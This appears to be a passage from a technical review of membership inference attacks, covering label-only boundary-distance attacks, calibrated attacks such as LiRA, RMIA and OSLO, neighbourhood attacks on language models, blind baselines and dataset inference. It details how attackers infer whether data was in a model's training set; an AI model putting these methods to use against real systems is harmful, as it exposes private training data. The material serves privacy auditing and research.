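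The cat behind the net is an *outlier member*. Suppose a classifier trained without this photograph gives "cat" a confidence of 0.40, and one trained with it gives 0.95. For a clear cat, the figures might be 0.985 and 0.990. Training on the photograph raises the confidence by 0.55 for the outlier but only 0.005 for the clear cat, so the outlier's membership affects the model much more. With a threshold of 0.90, an MSP detector would correctly accept the outlier only because the classifier had trained on it. But a confidence of 0.95 is not unusual in itself, so to infer membership an attacker needs some idea of what the confidence would have been without training on that photograph.

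Khalil and colleagues examined the members that their attack identified at an FPR of 1% on the network with 25% dropout. Most lay at the edges of their classes, such as a cat partly hidden by a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. For many of the identified images, the network relied on pixels that had little to do with the class, such as those of the net, which is consistent with memorisation. But they used only the loss from a single trained network, so they could not measure how much each image's presence in the training set had lowered its loss. They also contradict themselves about which outliers are vulnerable, first describing the exposed images as noisy or unclear and later suggesting that such images may resist attacks.

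### When membership is easier to detect

For some heavily overfitted models, a membership test can be almost perfect even though members and non-members come from the same distribution. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves this for certain two-layer networks with two classes. Such a network returns a single number, whose sign gives the class. If training has reached a particular kind of solution and the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, then with high probability the output has the same size, *m*, for every training example. The output is typically much smaller for a new example, so an attacker who knows the approximate value of *m* can test membership from the output alone.

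A linear model shows roughly why this happens. Its output can be a weighted sum of the inner products between the new input and each training input. Suppose there are ten training inputs, each with 10,000 random coordinates of +1 or −1, and their weights are equal in size. A training input's inner product with itself is 10,000. A fresh input's inner product with each training input is typically about 100 in size, and the ten terms partly cancel, so their sum is around 300. The output is therefore about 30 times as large for a training input as for a fresh one.

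These conditions are far from those of ordinary image classification. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the proof requires the number of training examples to be much smaller than the square root of the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR image that square root is about 55, while the training set has 50,000 images. Smorodinsky and colleagues report similar behaviour in experiments outside these conditions, including with deeper networks and handwritten digits.

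Detecting membership can also be easier than detecting OOD inputs when those inputs are very close to the training distribution. If *P* is pet photographs taken in January and *Q* is pet photographs taken in February, the two distributions are nearly identical, so no OOD detector could do much better than chance. But if a classifier had memorised an unusual photograph from January, its outputs could still reveal that the photograph was in the training set.

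The near-OOD tests described earlier were usually less difficult than detecting membership. ODIN's AUROC was 77.8% with the CIFAR-80 DenseNet and CIFAR-20 as the OOD data, well above the 60.3% for the membership attack on Khalil and colleagues' ordinary DenseNet. But the Mahalanobis detector reached only 53.7% in Li and colleagues' test with dogs as the unfamiliar class, while the membership attack on the label-smoothed DenseNet reached 67.3%. The networks and data differ, so these figures give only a rough comparison.

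## Using perturbations to test for training-set membership

Researchers have developed perturbation methods to detect training examples, which ODIN's step was not designed to do. These methods assume that members are harder to push across a decision boundary than non-members, a premise similar to the one about in-distribution inputs. Training raises the correct logit on each training example, which tends to move the boundary away from that example.

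In a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary and the confidence contain exactly the same information. If the confidence in the predicted class is *p* and the weights are *w*, then

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In a logistic regression model with a weight vector of length 2, an input classified with confidence 0.95 lies 1.47 from the decision boundary, and one classified with confidence 0.99 lies 2.30 from it. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) start from this case in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* and argue that a similar relationship should hold for deep networks. If so, an attacker could test for membership even on a service that returns only labels.

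### Estimating the distance from labels

Choquette-Choo and colleagues measure the distance with HopSkipJump, an existing adversarial attack that needs only predicted labels. The attacker knows the example's correct label and proceeds as follows.

1. Start from an image that the classifier does not assign to the correct class.
2. Search along the line between this image and the example for a point on the boundary.
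3. Submit small random variations of that point. Their labels show which side of the boundary each one is on, which gives an estimate of the boundary's direction.
4. Use this estimate to move to a new point, then search back towards the example for a closer point on the boundary.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out, and record the distance from the example to the final boundary point.

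An example that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero. The attacker labels an example a member if its distance exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker trains a similar classifier, called a shadow model, and measures distances for examples known to be in or out of the shadow model's training set.

A simpler method adds random noise to many copies of the example and counts how many the classifier still labels correctly. It also works on tabular data, where the attacker can flip yes-or-no entries at random. The table compares the balanced accuracy of these attacks with that of an attack that guesses membership only from whether the classifier labels the example correctly, and one that uses all the class probabilities.

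| Data | Correct classification | Class probabilities | Perturbation, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% (boundary distance) |
| MNIST digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% (boundary distance) |
| Purchase, shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% (noise) |
| Texas, hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% (noise) |
| Location, check-in records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% (noise) |
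| Adult, census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% (noise) |

The label-only attacks came close to those that use probabilities, and sometimes beat them. But on CIFAR-100, predicting membership from correct classification alone gave a balanced accuracy of 83.5%, and measuring the distance added only 4.5 points. The 83.5% implies a generalisation gap of 67 points, so this network was extremely overfitted.

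The attacks also work against defences that hide membership by altering the reported probabilities. One such defence, MemGuard, reduced the probability-based attack on MNIST to 50.0% but left the boundary attack at 57.8%, because MemGuard never changes a label. In a CIFAR-10 test, the boundary attack needed a modest number of queries, about 2,500 per image, to match the probability-based attack. With fewer than 300 queries, random noise worked better than the boundary attack.

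A classifier can also resist a perturbation because it was trained on it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,500 images and on shifted copies of them. Shifts of five pixels improved generalisation, raising test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%. They also made the boundary attack less accurate, but an attack that submitted shifted copies and checked their labels became more accurate.

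Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, developed a similar boundary attack that needs no shadow model. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the average distance to the decision boundary was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. This classifier was also heavily overfitted. Predicting membership only from whether the classifier labeled an input correctly gave an AUROC of 81.5%, which implies a gap of 63 points between training and test accuracy. The boundary attack with 131 queries reached only 82.3%.

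To choose a threshold without shadow data, Li and Zhang measure the distances of 100 images of random noise, which are certainly not members. Any threshold between roughly the 30th and 80th percentiles of these distances worked well on their overfitted classifiers. But random noise is far-OOD, so its distances may not resemble those of new photographs from *P*. The choice of threshold would matter more on a classifier whose members and non-members lie at similar distances.

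### Results on correctly classified examples

Every boundary attack includes the correct-classification test, because misclassified examples get a distance of zero. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) therefore evaluated the attack only on correctly classified members and non-members. This restriction lowered the AUROC from 69.8% to 62.9% on the least overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier and from 82.2% to 72.7% on the most overfitted one. The distance still contained some information about membership, but at an FPR of 0.1% the attack identified at most 0.4% of members on any of the six classifiers tested.

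Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, found even less information about membership, although they told the attacker the membership status of up to 80% of the examples. They moved each image along the gradient of the loss until its label changed, then searched for the decision boundary between the last two points. On correctly classified images, the attack's balanced accuracy was between 49% and 53% for all nine classifiers. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the average distance to the boundary was 51.3 for members and 50.3 for non-members, with a standard deviation of about 15 for both.

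Inaccurate distances in Rezaei and Liu's experiments are a more likely reason for Xu's better results than overfitting alone. One of Rezaei and Liu's classifiers, a CIFAR-100 AlexNet, had a generalisation gap of 49 points, yet the distance attack on it reached only 50.5%. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the average distance was nearly the same for correctly classified and misclassified training images (51.3 and 51.2). Classifiers usually have smaller margins on images they get wrong, so the procedure may have captured little of the true distance. Rezaei and Liu acknowledge that a better method might reveal more.

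HopSkipJump can overestimate the distance to the boundary. It starts from a random image, and Xu found that the class of this image strongly affects which part of the boundary the search reaches. For 93 of 200 images, the standard version found a boundary point more than 10% farther away than the closest one found by any tested version. Xu's version starts from an image of every class and gradually drops the classes whose boundaries seem farthest away. It came within 10% of the shortest known distance for 199 of the 200 images.

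### Why a large gradient can mean opposite things

Rezaei and Liu also tested the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They reasoned that a large gradient means the classifier would be more confident about some nearby input, which suggests that it did not train on the original input. ODIN, in contrast, treats a large gradient as a sign that an input is in-distribution.

The two methods measure different gradients. For a correctly classified image, the loss is the negative log-probability of the top class at *T* = 1, whereas ODIN normally uses *T* = 1,000. By the earlier two-class formula, the gradient at *T* = 1 is very small whenever the confidence is close to 1, while the gradient at *T* = 1,000 follows the gradient of the margin. In the table's invented example, the member has the larger gradient on one measure and the smaller one on the other.

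| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 6 | 3 |
| Confidence | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 1-norm of the margin's gradient | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1-norm of the loss gradient at *T* = 1 | 4.9 | 71 |
| 1-norm of ODIN's gradient at *T* = 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

ODIN benefits if ID images have larger gradients than OOD images of similar confidence. Rezaei and Liu instead compare members with non-members without matching them for confidence, so a small loss gradient may simply reflect members' higher confidence.

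Their gradient attack uses seven summary statistics, including several norms. On correctly classified images from a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it had a balanced accuracy of 70.2% and an FPR of 6.1%, compared with 60.6% and 77.2% for an attack based on confidence. On the other eight classifiers, the gradient attack's accuracy was below 57%. A test at equal confidence, like the one described earlier for OOD inputs, would show whether the gradient adds information about membership beyond what confidence provides.

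### Removing each example's own difficulty

An image may be far from the decision boundary because the classifier trained on it, or only because it is easy to classify. Suppose a photograph of a cat behind a net would have a distance of 0.5 if it were left out of training and 0.6 if it were included. The classifier trained on this photograph but not on a clear photograph of a cat, which has a distance of 1.5. Ranking by distance alone puts the non-member above the member. Subtracting the distance each image would have as a non-member leaves 0.1 for the member and 0 for the non-member, which corrects the ranking.

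The effect of this subtraction, called calibration, is easy to calculate for illustrative normal distributions. If the averages of the two groups differ by *d* and both have standard deviation *s*, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Comparison | Difference in averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
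|---|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Members and non-members | 0.1 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Members and non-members, after calibration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 76% |

Training on an example has the same effect, 0.1, in both membership rows. Calibration removes only the differences between examples that are unrelated to membership. At an FPR of 0.1%, calibration would raise the TPR from about 0.2% to 1.8%. The same formula gives an AUROC of only about 52% for the distances that Rezaei and Liu measured on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

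An attacker doesn't know what boundary distance an image would have if it were not in the training set, and has to estimate it. Xu shifts the image by one pixel up, down, left and right, measures the boundary distance of each copy, and subtracts their average from the distance of the original. On correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, this relative distance and the improved search together raised the AUROC from 62.9% to 71.5%. The improved search alone gave 63.8%, so most of the gain came from the subtraction.

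At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate rose from 0% to 1.4%. If this test used 500 members and 500 non-members, as Xu's other comparisons did, the attack found seven members with no false positives, and seven is too few for a precise estimate. The method also depends on the shifted copies behaving like non-members, which is doubtful for a classifier trained on randomly shifted images because training may have included the same copies. Subtracting their distances would then remove some of the evidence of membership.

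*OSLO* ("one-shot label-only"; Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) instead calibrates the size of the perturbation. This attack sends just one query to the classifier under test.

1. Train several substitute classifiers on other images from the same distribution.
2. Perturb the image gradually, using the gradients of some of these classifiers.
3. Stop when the remaining substitutes give the correct class a probability below a chosen threshold.
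4. Submit the perturbed image to the classifier under test. If it still returns the correct label, call the image a member.

None of the substitutes trained on the image, so the perturbation is about large enough to fool a classifier that did not train on it. An image of a clearly visible cat gets a larger perturbation than an image of a cat behind a net. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier label-only attack.

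In an ablation, Peng and colleagues used a perturbation of 16/255 for every CIFAR-10 image, and the TPR was 2.3% at an FPR of 1.4%. With sizes set individually for each image, the TPR was about 10% at an FPR of 1%, even when the substitutes were trained with a different algorithm from the classifier under test.

At its most cautious setting on CIFAR-10, OSLO found 5% of the members, and 96.2% of its "member" labels were correct. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so OSLO correctly labeled about 50 images as members and mislabeled about two. With ten times as many non-members and the same error rates, it would mislabel about 20, and only 71% of its "member" labels would be correct.

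### Calibrating with reference models and examples

An attacker who can see confidence values can calibrate them without perturbing the image. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, trains many shadow models on random samples of data, including the example in question in half of them. It converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct class to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

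The attack fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained on the example and another to the values from models not trained on it. It then computes the same quantity for the classifier under test and divides that value's probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio is evidence that the example was in the classifier's training set.

Suppose the two distributions for the cat behind a net are centred on the confidences from the earlier example, 0.40 without training on the photograph and 0.95 with it, and both have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If the classifier under test gives a confidence of 0.95, the ratio is about 273. For a clear cat, where the centres are 0.985 and 0.990, a confidence of 0.990 gives a ratio of only 1.09. The evidence of training-set membership is therefore far stronger for the cat behind a net,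 even though the clear cat has the higher confidence.

A threshold on the loss alone cannot make this distinction. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack that used such a threshold had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but its "member" label was correct for only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses. Its predictions for the 1% with the highest losses were all correct, so it could identify non-members with confidence, but not members.

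The table compares LiRA with this attack and two others that Carlini and colleagues tested. MERLIN measures how the loss varies when the attacker adds random noise to the image. The attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about outliers. Each TPR is at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | TPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
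| MERLIN | 59.4% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

MERLIN found almost no members at this error rate, even with 100 noisy queries per image, so perturbing an input does not by itself solve the problem of varying difficulty. LiRA also uses several altered copies of each image, such as flipped ones, but compares the model's responses with those of shadow models on the same copies.

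Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 CIFAR-10 classifiers on random halves of a dataset and compared each image's losses on models trained with and without it. Some outliers, like the cat behind the net, had high losses when left out of training and very low losses when included. Choquette-Choo and colleagues likewise found that their label-only attacks were more precise when they targeted only outliers, unless the classifier had strong regularisation or differential privacy.

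Training the shadow models takes most of LiRA's computation. The CIFAR tests used 256 models at about six minutes each, or nearly 26 hours. The attacker can reuse the same models for every image in the dataset. A version that needs less computation uses only models that were not trained on the example, so the attacker can train them in advance. It tests whether the observed confidence is unusually high for a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than that of the full version.

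RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, is designed to work with only a few reference models. It also compares the example with other examples from the population. Let *r*(*x*) be the confidence of the classifier under test in the correct label of *x*, divided by the average confidence of the reference models. The membership score is the share of reference examples *z* for which

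$$\frac{r(x)}{r(z)}\ge\gamma$$

where γ is a constant near 1. Suppose the reference models have an average confidence of 0.675 for the cat behind a net and 0.9875 for the clear cat. The classifier under test gives 0.95 and 0.990, so the values of *r* are 1.41 and 1.003. If four reference examples have values of 0.90, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.30 and γ is 1, the cat behind a net exceeds all four and scores 100%, while the clear cat exceeds two and scores 50%. The reference examples show how much the confidence of this particular classifier normally differs from that of the reference models.

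Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tested RMIA with OOD images as the non-members and reported that it performed better than earlier attacks. This result matters to an auditor whose candidate examples may include unusual inputs, but it is weak evidence of how well RMIA separates members from new examples from the same distribution.

### Perturbing text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage is the average negative log-probability of the tokens. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the passage, or only that the passage is easy to predict. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) address this in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*. Their attack replaces a few words to make *n* altered versions $\tilde x_i$, called neighbours, and computes

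$$\text{score}(x)=L(x)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde x_i)$$

A strongly negative score is evidence of membership. Suppose an unusual passage has a loss of 2.1 and its neighbours average 2.7, while a cliché has a loss of 1.5 and its neighbours average 1.6. The unusual passage scores −0.6 and the cliché −0.1, so the evidence of membership is stronger for the unusual passage, even though its loss is higher. The neighbours serve the same purpose as Xu's shifted images.

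The neighbourhood attack relies on members responding more strongly to perturbation than non-members, whereas the boundary attack relies on them being more resistant. Both assumptions can hold because the neighbourhood attack measures the change in loss, while the boundary attack measures how much an input can change before its predicted label does. If a model has memorised the exact wording of a passage, changing a word can raise its loss sharply. An image classifier trained on a photograph can have a large margin on it, so a small change does not alter the label.

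*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extends the neighbourhood approach to models that take text together with an image, video or audio clip. For each example, FiMMIA makes 24 altered versions of the text, called neighbours, by masking and refilling words, or by deleting, duplicating or swapping tokens. It leaves the image, video or audio unchanged. A separate neural network receives the differences in loss and in embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) between the original and each neighbour. For each neighbour, the network estimates the probability that the original was in the training set, and FiMMIA averages the 24 estimates.

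Emelyanov and colleagues train this detector by running the same examples through two models, only one of which they have fine-tuned on those examples. Each text therefore appears with both labels, "member" and "non-member", so the detector cannot identify members by topic or style and has to use the losses.

When the detector was trained and tested on the same image model, its AUROC was between 96.2% and 99.7%. Averaged over all pairs of training and test models, it was 88.7% for images, 88.4% for video and 81.3% for audio. Some results in the tables are below 65%, although Emelyanov and colleagues write that every result exceeded that figure. For example, a detector trained on one video model had an AUROC of 53.6%, close to chance, on a model from another family.

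The FiMMIA paper also compares FiMMIA with MM-Detect, another method for finding benchmark data in a model's training set, and reports that their results agree almost entirely. But if a dataset counts as leaked when FiMMIA flags more than 10% of it, the two methods agree in only seven of the 12 cases. For one model, FiMMIA flagged none of a captioning dataset that MM-Detect classed as leaked. It is not known which datasets these models were trained on, so the comparison cannot establish which method is right.

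FiMMIA needs the model's loss on each text, which many commercial services do not provide. Checking one dataset took about 10 hours on a single GPU. FiMMIA's training examples of leaked data all come from fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The high AUROCs therefore may not hold for data from a model's original training, where membership attacks on language models have generally performed much worse in controlled tests.

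## Checking a claim that data was used in training

A membership attack can have a high AUROC without detecting training if the members and non-members in the test come from different distributions. Suppose an auditor tests the cat-and-dog classifier on 1,000 training photographs from 2019 and 1,000 photographs taken in 2025, after training had finished. Newer phones take sharper pictures, and an OOD detector gives the older photograph the higher score in 90% of pairs, so it appears to have an AUROC of 90% as a membership test. If the auditor replaces the members with 1,000 photographs from 2019 that the developer never had, the AUROC stays at about 90%, even though neither group contains a member.

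Non-members from another website, or from a collection with different filtering rules, can cause the same error. This problem is common with large models because their developers rarely publish a random held-out part of the training data, so researchers have to assemble non-members afterwards.

### Classifiers that never consult the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets that researchers had built to evaluate attacks on large text and image models. For each dataset, they made a blind baseline, a classifier that separates supposed members from supposed non-members without using the model under test. The blind baselines beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets.

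Some of the datasets have a temporal shift because the non-members date from after the model's training cutoff. For others, researchers tried to repeat the original collection process but introduced small differences. Even after careful matching, two groups can look alike on average while a few unusual examples are still identifiable as belonging to one group.

The blind classifiers are simple. One extracts dates from the text, another counts words and ignores their order, and a third looks for rare words or phrases that occur mostly in members. Those that learn from the data train on 80% of the examples and are tested on the rest.

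| Dataset | Supposed members | Supposed non-members | Metric | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books from 2023 onwards | AUROC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | Older Wikipedia articles | Articles from after August 2023 | AUROC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
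| Temporal arXiv | Preprints from before July 2020 | Preprints from August 2020 | AUROC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all against one month | All preprints from before March 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Preprints from February 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
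| Gutenberg | Old books added to Project Gutenberg before February 2019 | Old books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, just checking whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 gave a TPR of 52.3%. Preprints written only a month apart also differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. In LAION-MI, a few members contained Russian letters or special spaces that the translation software never produced. The Gutenberg books all date from 1850 to 1910, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces, including changing a link's ending from .htm to .html. Without the formatting, the blind attack's TPR fell to 16.6%, slightly below the published attack's.

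Three of the margins are under one percentage point, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the datasets that were not public, so some comparisons are inexact. Most of their classifiers also learn from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks do not. But if a classifier can separate the groups well without the model, an attack's score on those groups does not indicate how much information the attack got from the model, whichever method scores higher. The attack may still detect some membership, but that dataset cannot be used to show it.

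### Matching members and non-members

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built *OLMo-Detect* to remove these mismatches. It uses OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. It covers nine kinds of text from three stages of training: pre-training on large general collections, mid-training on selected higher-quality data, and post-training on examples of instructions and answers.

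The non-members come from the same sources as the training data, either from held-out parts or from text that the developers did not use. Where the developers had filtered a source by quality, randomly chosen rejected text would be of lower quality than the members. Shi and colleagues therefore took non-members from just below the quality threshold and members from just above it. They also split each candidate non-member into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and kept it only if fewer than 20% of these occurred in the training data. The average overlap was 5.3%.

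They then searched the training data for a matching set of members. If *B* is the set of non-members and *A* the pool of possible members, the search looks for

$$A^*=\arg\min_{A'\subseteq A}\ \mathrm{JSD}(p_{A'},p_B)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the token frequencies of two sets differ, from 0 for identical frequencies to 1. The second term penalises differences in the average and spread of the dates, where the texts have dates. Both sets must contain the same number of texts, and their total lengths may differ by at most 250 tokens, out of about 217,000.

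A blind word-count classifier then had an AUROC between 48% and 52% on every kind of text. The search had already matched the token frequencies that such a classifier uses, which weakens this check. A blind classifier that used word order or document structure would test the matching more independently.

The table gives the AUROC of the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, averaged over four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

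| Method | Main signal | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | Likelihood | 59% | 78% | 67% | 68% |
| DCPDD | Likelihood | 61% | 76% | 64% | 67% |
| Min-K% | Likelihood | 57% | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| PAC | Likelihood | 60% | 75% | 61% | 66% |
| Perplexity | Likelihood | 56% | 74% | 66% | 65% |
| CAMIA | Likelihood | 54% | 76% | 66% | 65% |
| Lowercase | Likelihood | 58% | 69% | 63% | 63% |
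| Neighbourhood attack | Perturbation | 55% | 68% | 55% | 59% |
| EMMIA | Likelihood | 58% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Min-K%++ | Likelihood | 51% | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| CDD | Output distribution | 51% | 57% | 50% | 52% |
| Guided Instruction | Prompting | 48% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| DCQ | Prompting | 50% | 53% | 45% | 49% |
| Self-Critique | Output distribution | – | – | 47% | 47% |
| ReCaLL | Likelihood | 53% | 36% | 50% | 46% |

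Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best, at 68%. It compares the model's loss on a passage with the passage's size after ordinary file compression. The best of three further attacks that learn from labelled examples also reached 68%, but it fell to 61% when its labelled examples came from other kinds of text.

The neighbourhood attack, which compares a passage's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies, had an AUROC of 59%. Perplexity, which uses only the loss on the original passage, had an AUROC of 65%, so the comparison with altered copies seems to have added noise or removed some of the evidence of membership. The neighbourhood attack's AUROC rose with model size, from 56% on the smallest model to 63% on the largest.

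The high mid-training figures come mostly from purpose-built mathematics exercises, on which the eight most effective methods averaged 86%, compared with 59% on everything else. Ordinary web pages and forum posts about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text. The exercises also caused ReCaLL's poor result. ReCaLL is based on the assumption that putting a non-member passage in front of a member disrupts the model's predictions. The exercises have such a rigid format that the added passage worked as an example and improved the predictions instead. ReCaLL's AUROC on one set of school problems was 10%.

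Shi and colleagues built a deliberately shifted version by keeping the non-members and choosing the members at random, matching only the number and length of the texts. They could do this for seven of the nine kinds of text. Every attack's AUROC changed significantly on at least three of those seven, and the largest change was 42 percentage points. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On mathematical web pages, the shift raised perplexity's AUROC by 29 points and lowered Zlib's by 31. A mismatch can therefore hide evidence of membership or create false evidence of it, so an AUROC near 50% on mismatched data does not show that a model leaks nothing.

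The neighbourhood attack's AUROC changed less, by at most 12 points, though it rose on five of the seven kinds of text. A plausible reason for the smaller change is that an altered copy keeps the topic and style of the original, so subtracting the copy's loss removes part of any difference between the groups.

### Image generators

Attacks on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have the same problem. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, point out that earlier tests also used models trained on a small dataset for hundreds of passes. Large commercial models are trained on most images only once or twice, so they memorise less.

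The table shows five of their tests. PFAMI is an attack that measures how the model's estimated probability fluctuates around an image. The blind baseline is an image classifier that does not use the diffusion model, and its rates are for images it was not trained on.

| Model | Members / non-members | PFAMI, AUROC | Blind TPR | Blind FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 500 passes | Two different collections of faces | 91.7% | 99.3% | 0.9% |
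| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / MS-COCO | 58.7% | 90.0% | 11.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / LAION with translated captions | 51.0% | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / MS-COCO | 50.3% | 88.0% | 15.6% |
| Kohaku-XL | Two parts of one comic-image collection | 49.8% | 42.0% | 30.6% |

Liang and You treat the last three tests as realistic, with little or no mismatch, and PFAMI does no better than chance on them. But their blind baseline suggests that the matching is worse than they claim, because it separates the CommonCanvas images almost as well as those in the second row. Even for the comic images, its TPR exceeds its FPR by 11 points, far more than chance would produce with 2,500 images in each group. PFAMI's failure on CommonCanvas fits the OLMo-Detect finding that a mismatch does not always raise an attack's score.

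Attacks that train a classifier on the diffusion model's gradients did better. In the third row's test, one of them had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 27%, a much wider gap than the blind baseline's. This could be real evidence of membership, but the blind baseline used only the images. Das and colleagues found traces of translation in captions from the same source, so the attack may have been responding partly to the captions.

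### Pooling weak signals over a dataset

If single examples reveal so little, an auditor can ask whether a whole dataset was in the training data. This is dataset inference. It computes a membership score for each item in the suspect dataset and for each item in a comparison set of known non-members, then tests whether the two averages differ. With *n* items in each group, averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the test statistic is

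$$z=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2/n+\sigma_B^2/n}}$$

Suppose training shifts the average score by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the earlier example where the AUROC for single items was 56% before calibration. With 1,000 independent items in each group, *z* is 0.2 × √500 ≈ 4.5. A difference this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about four times in a million.

The items have to be independent. If each group has ten passages from each of 100 books, and the scores of passages from the same book have a 0.3 correlation, the variance of each average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be with independent passages. The same difference then gives a *z* of only 2.3.

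Pooling amplifies a distribution shift in the same way. If neither group was in the training data but their averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations because of style, *z* is 2.2 with 1,000 items per group and 7.1 with 10,000. Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, prove that the p-value, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance, falls roughly exponentially with *n* whenever the true averages differ at all. They tested Pythia-12B, an open language model, on 2024 web pages, with 2024 BBC news as the comparison set. The model had not been trained on either, but the test returned a very low p-value, which an auditor would have taken as proof of training.

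Ren and colleagues propose comparing each text with its own paraphrase instead. They keep the first half of a passage, paraphrase the second half, and measure how much the model's loss on the second half rises. If the model has trained on the passage, the first half tends to prompt the original second half, so the paraphrase raises the loss more. Paraphrasing the whole passage had a much smaller effect. The method avoids comparing two sources directly, but distribution can still affect the result, because a paraphrase may raise the loss more for a distinctive style than for a plain one even when the model has seen neither.

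A model that was not trained on the data provides a useful control. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) use one in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of further rows without retraining. The researchers manipulate the table in 20 ways and combine the responses into 678 features. In one manipulation, they copy the rows in question into the labelled part with wrong labels. A model trained on the table may still predict the right labels, while other models tend to repeat the wrong ones.

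When the auditor already knows some of the training tables, the method had an AUROC of 99% on the model SAP-RPT-1-OSS. With the same tables and labels, it reached 69% on the control model, which had not been trained on any of the tables. Much of the apparent success above chance (50%) could therefore be achieved from differences in distribution alone. For another model, TabDPT, the AUROC was 70% on the model and 61% on the control, and for two others there was little or no difference between model and control.

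An outside owner who knows only non-members has a harder task. In that setting, the AUROC was 65% on SAP-RPT-1-OSS and 44% on the control. The control had a different design from the models under test, so some of the difference could come from how each model handles real tables. Synthetic tables that kept only the column distributions and correlations of real ones also produced a signal, so a positive result does not necessarily depend on the particular rows an owner wants to protect.

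Correcting for a mismatch adds its own uncertainty. Braun (2026) encountered this in *Excess Separability*, a preprint on benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. His method trains a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to separate suspect questions from reference questions. It then subtracts a baseline, which he estimates by splitting the reference questions into two groups that differ in surface features.

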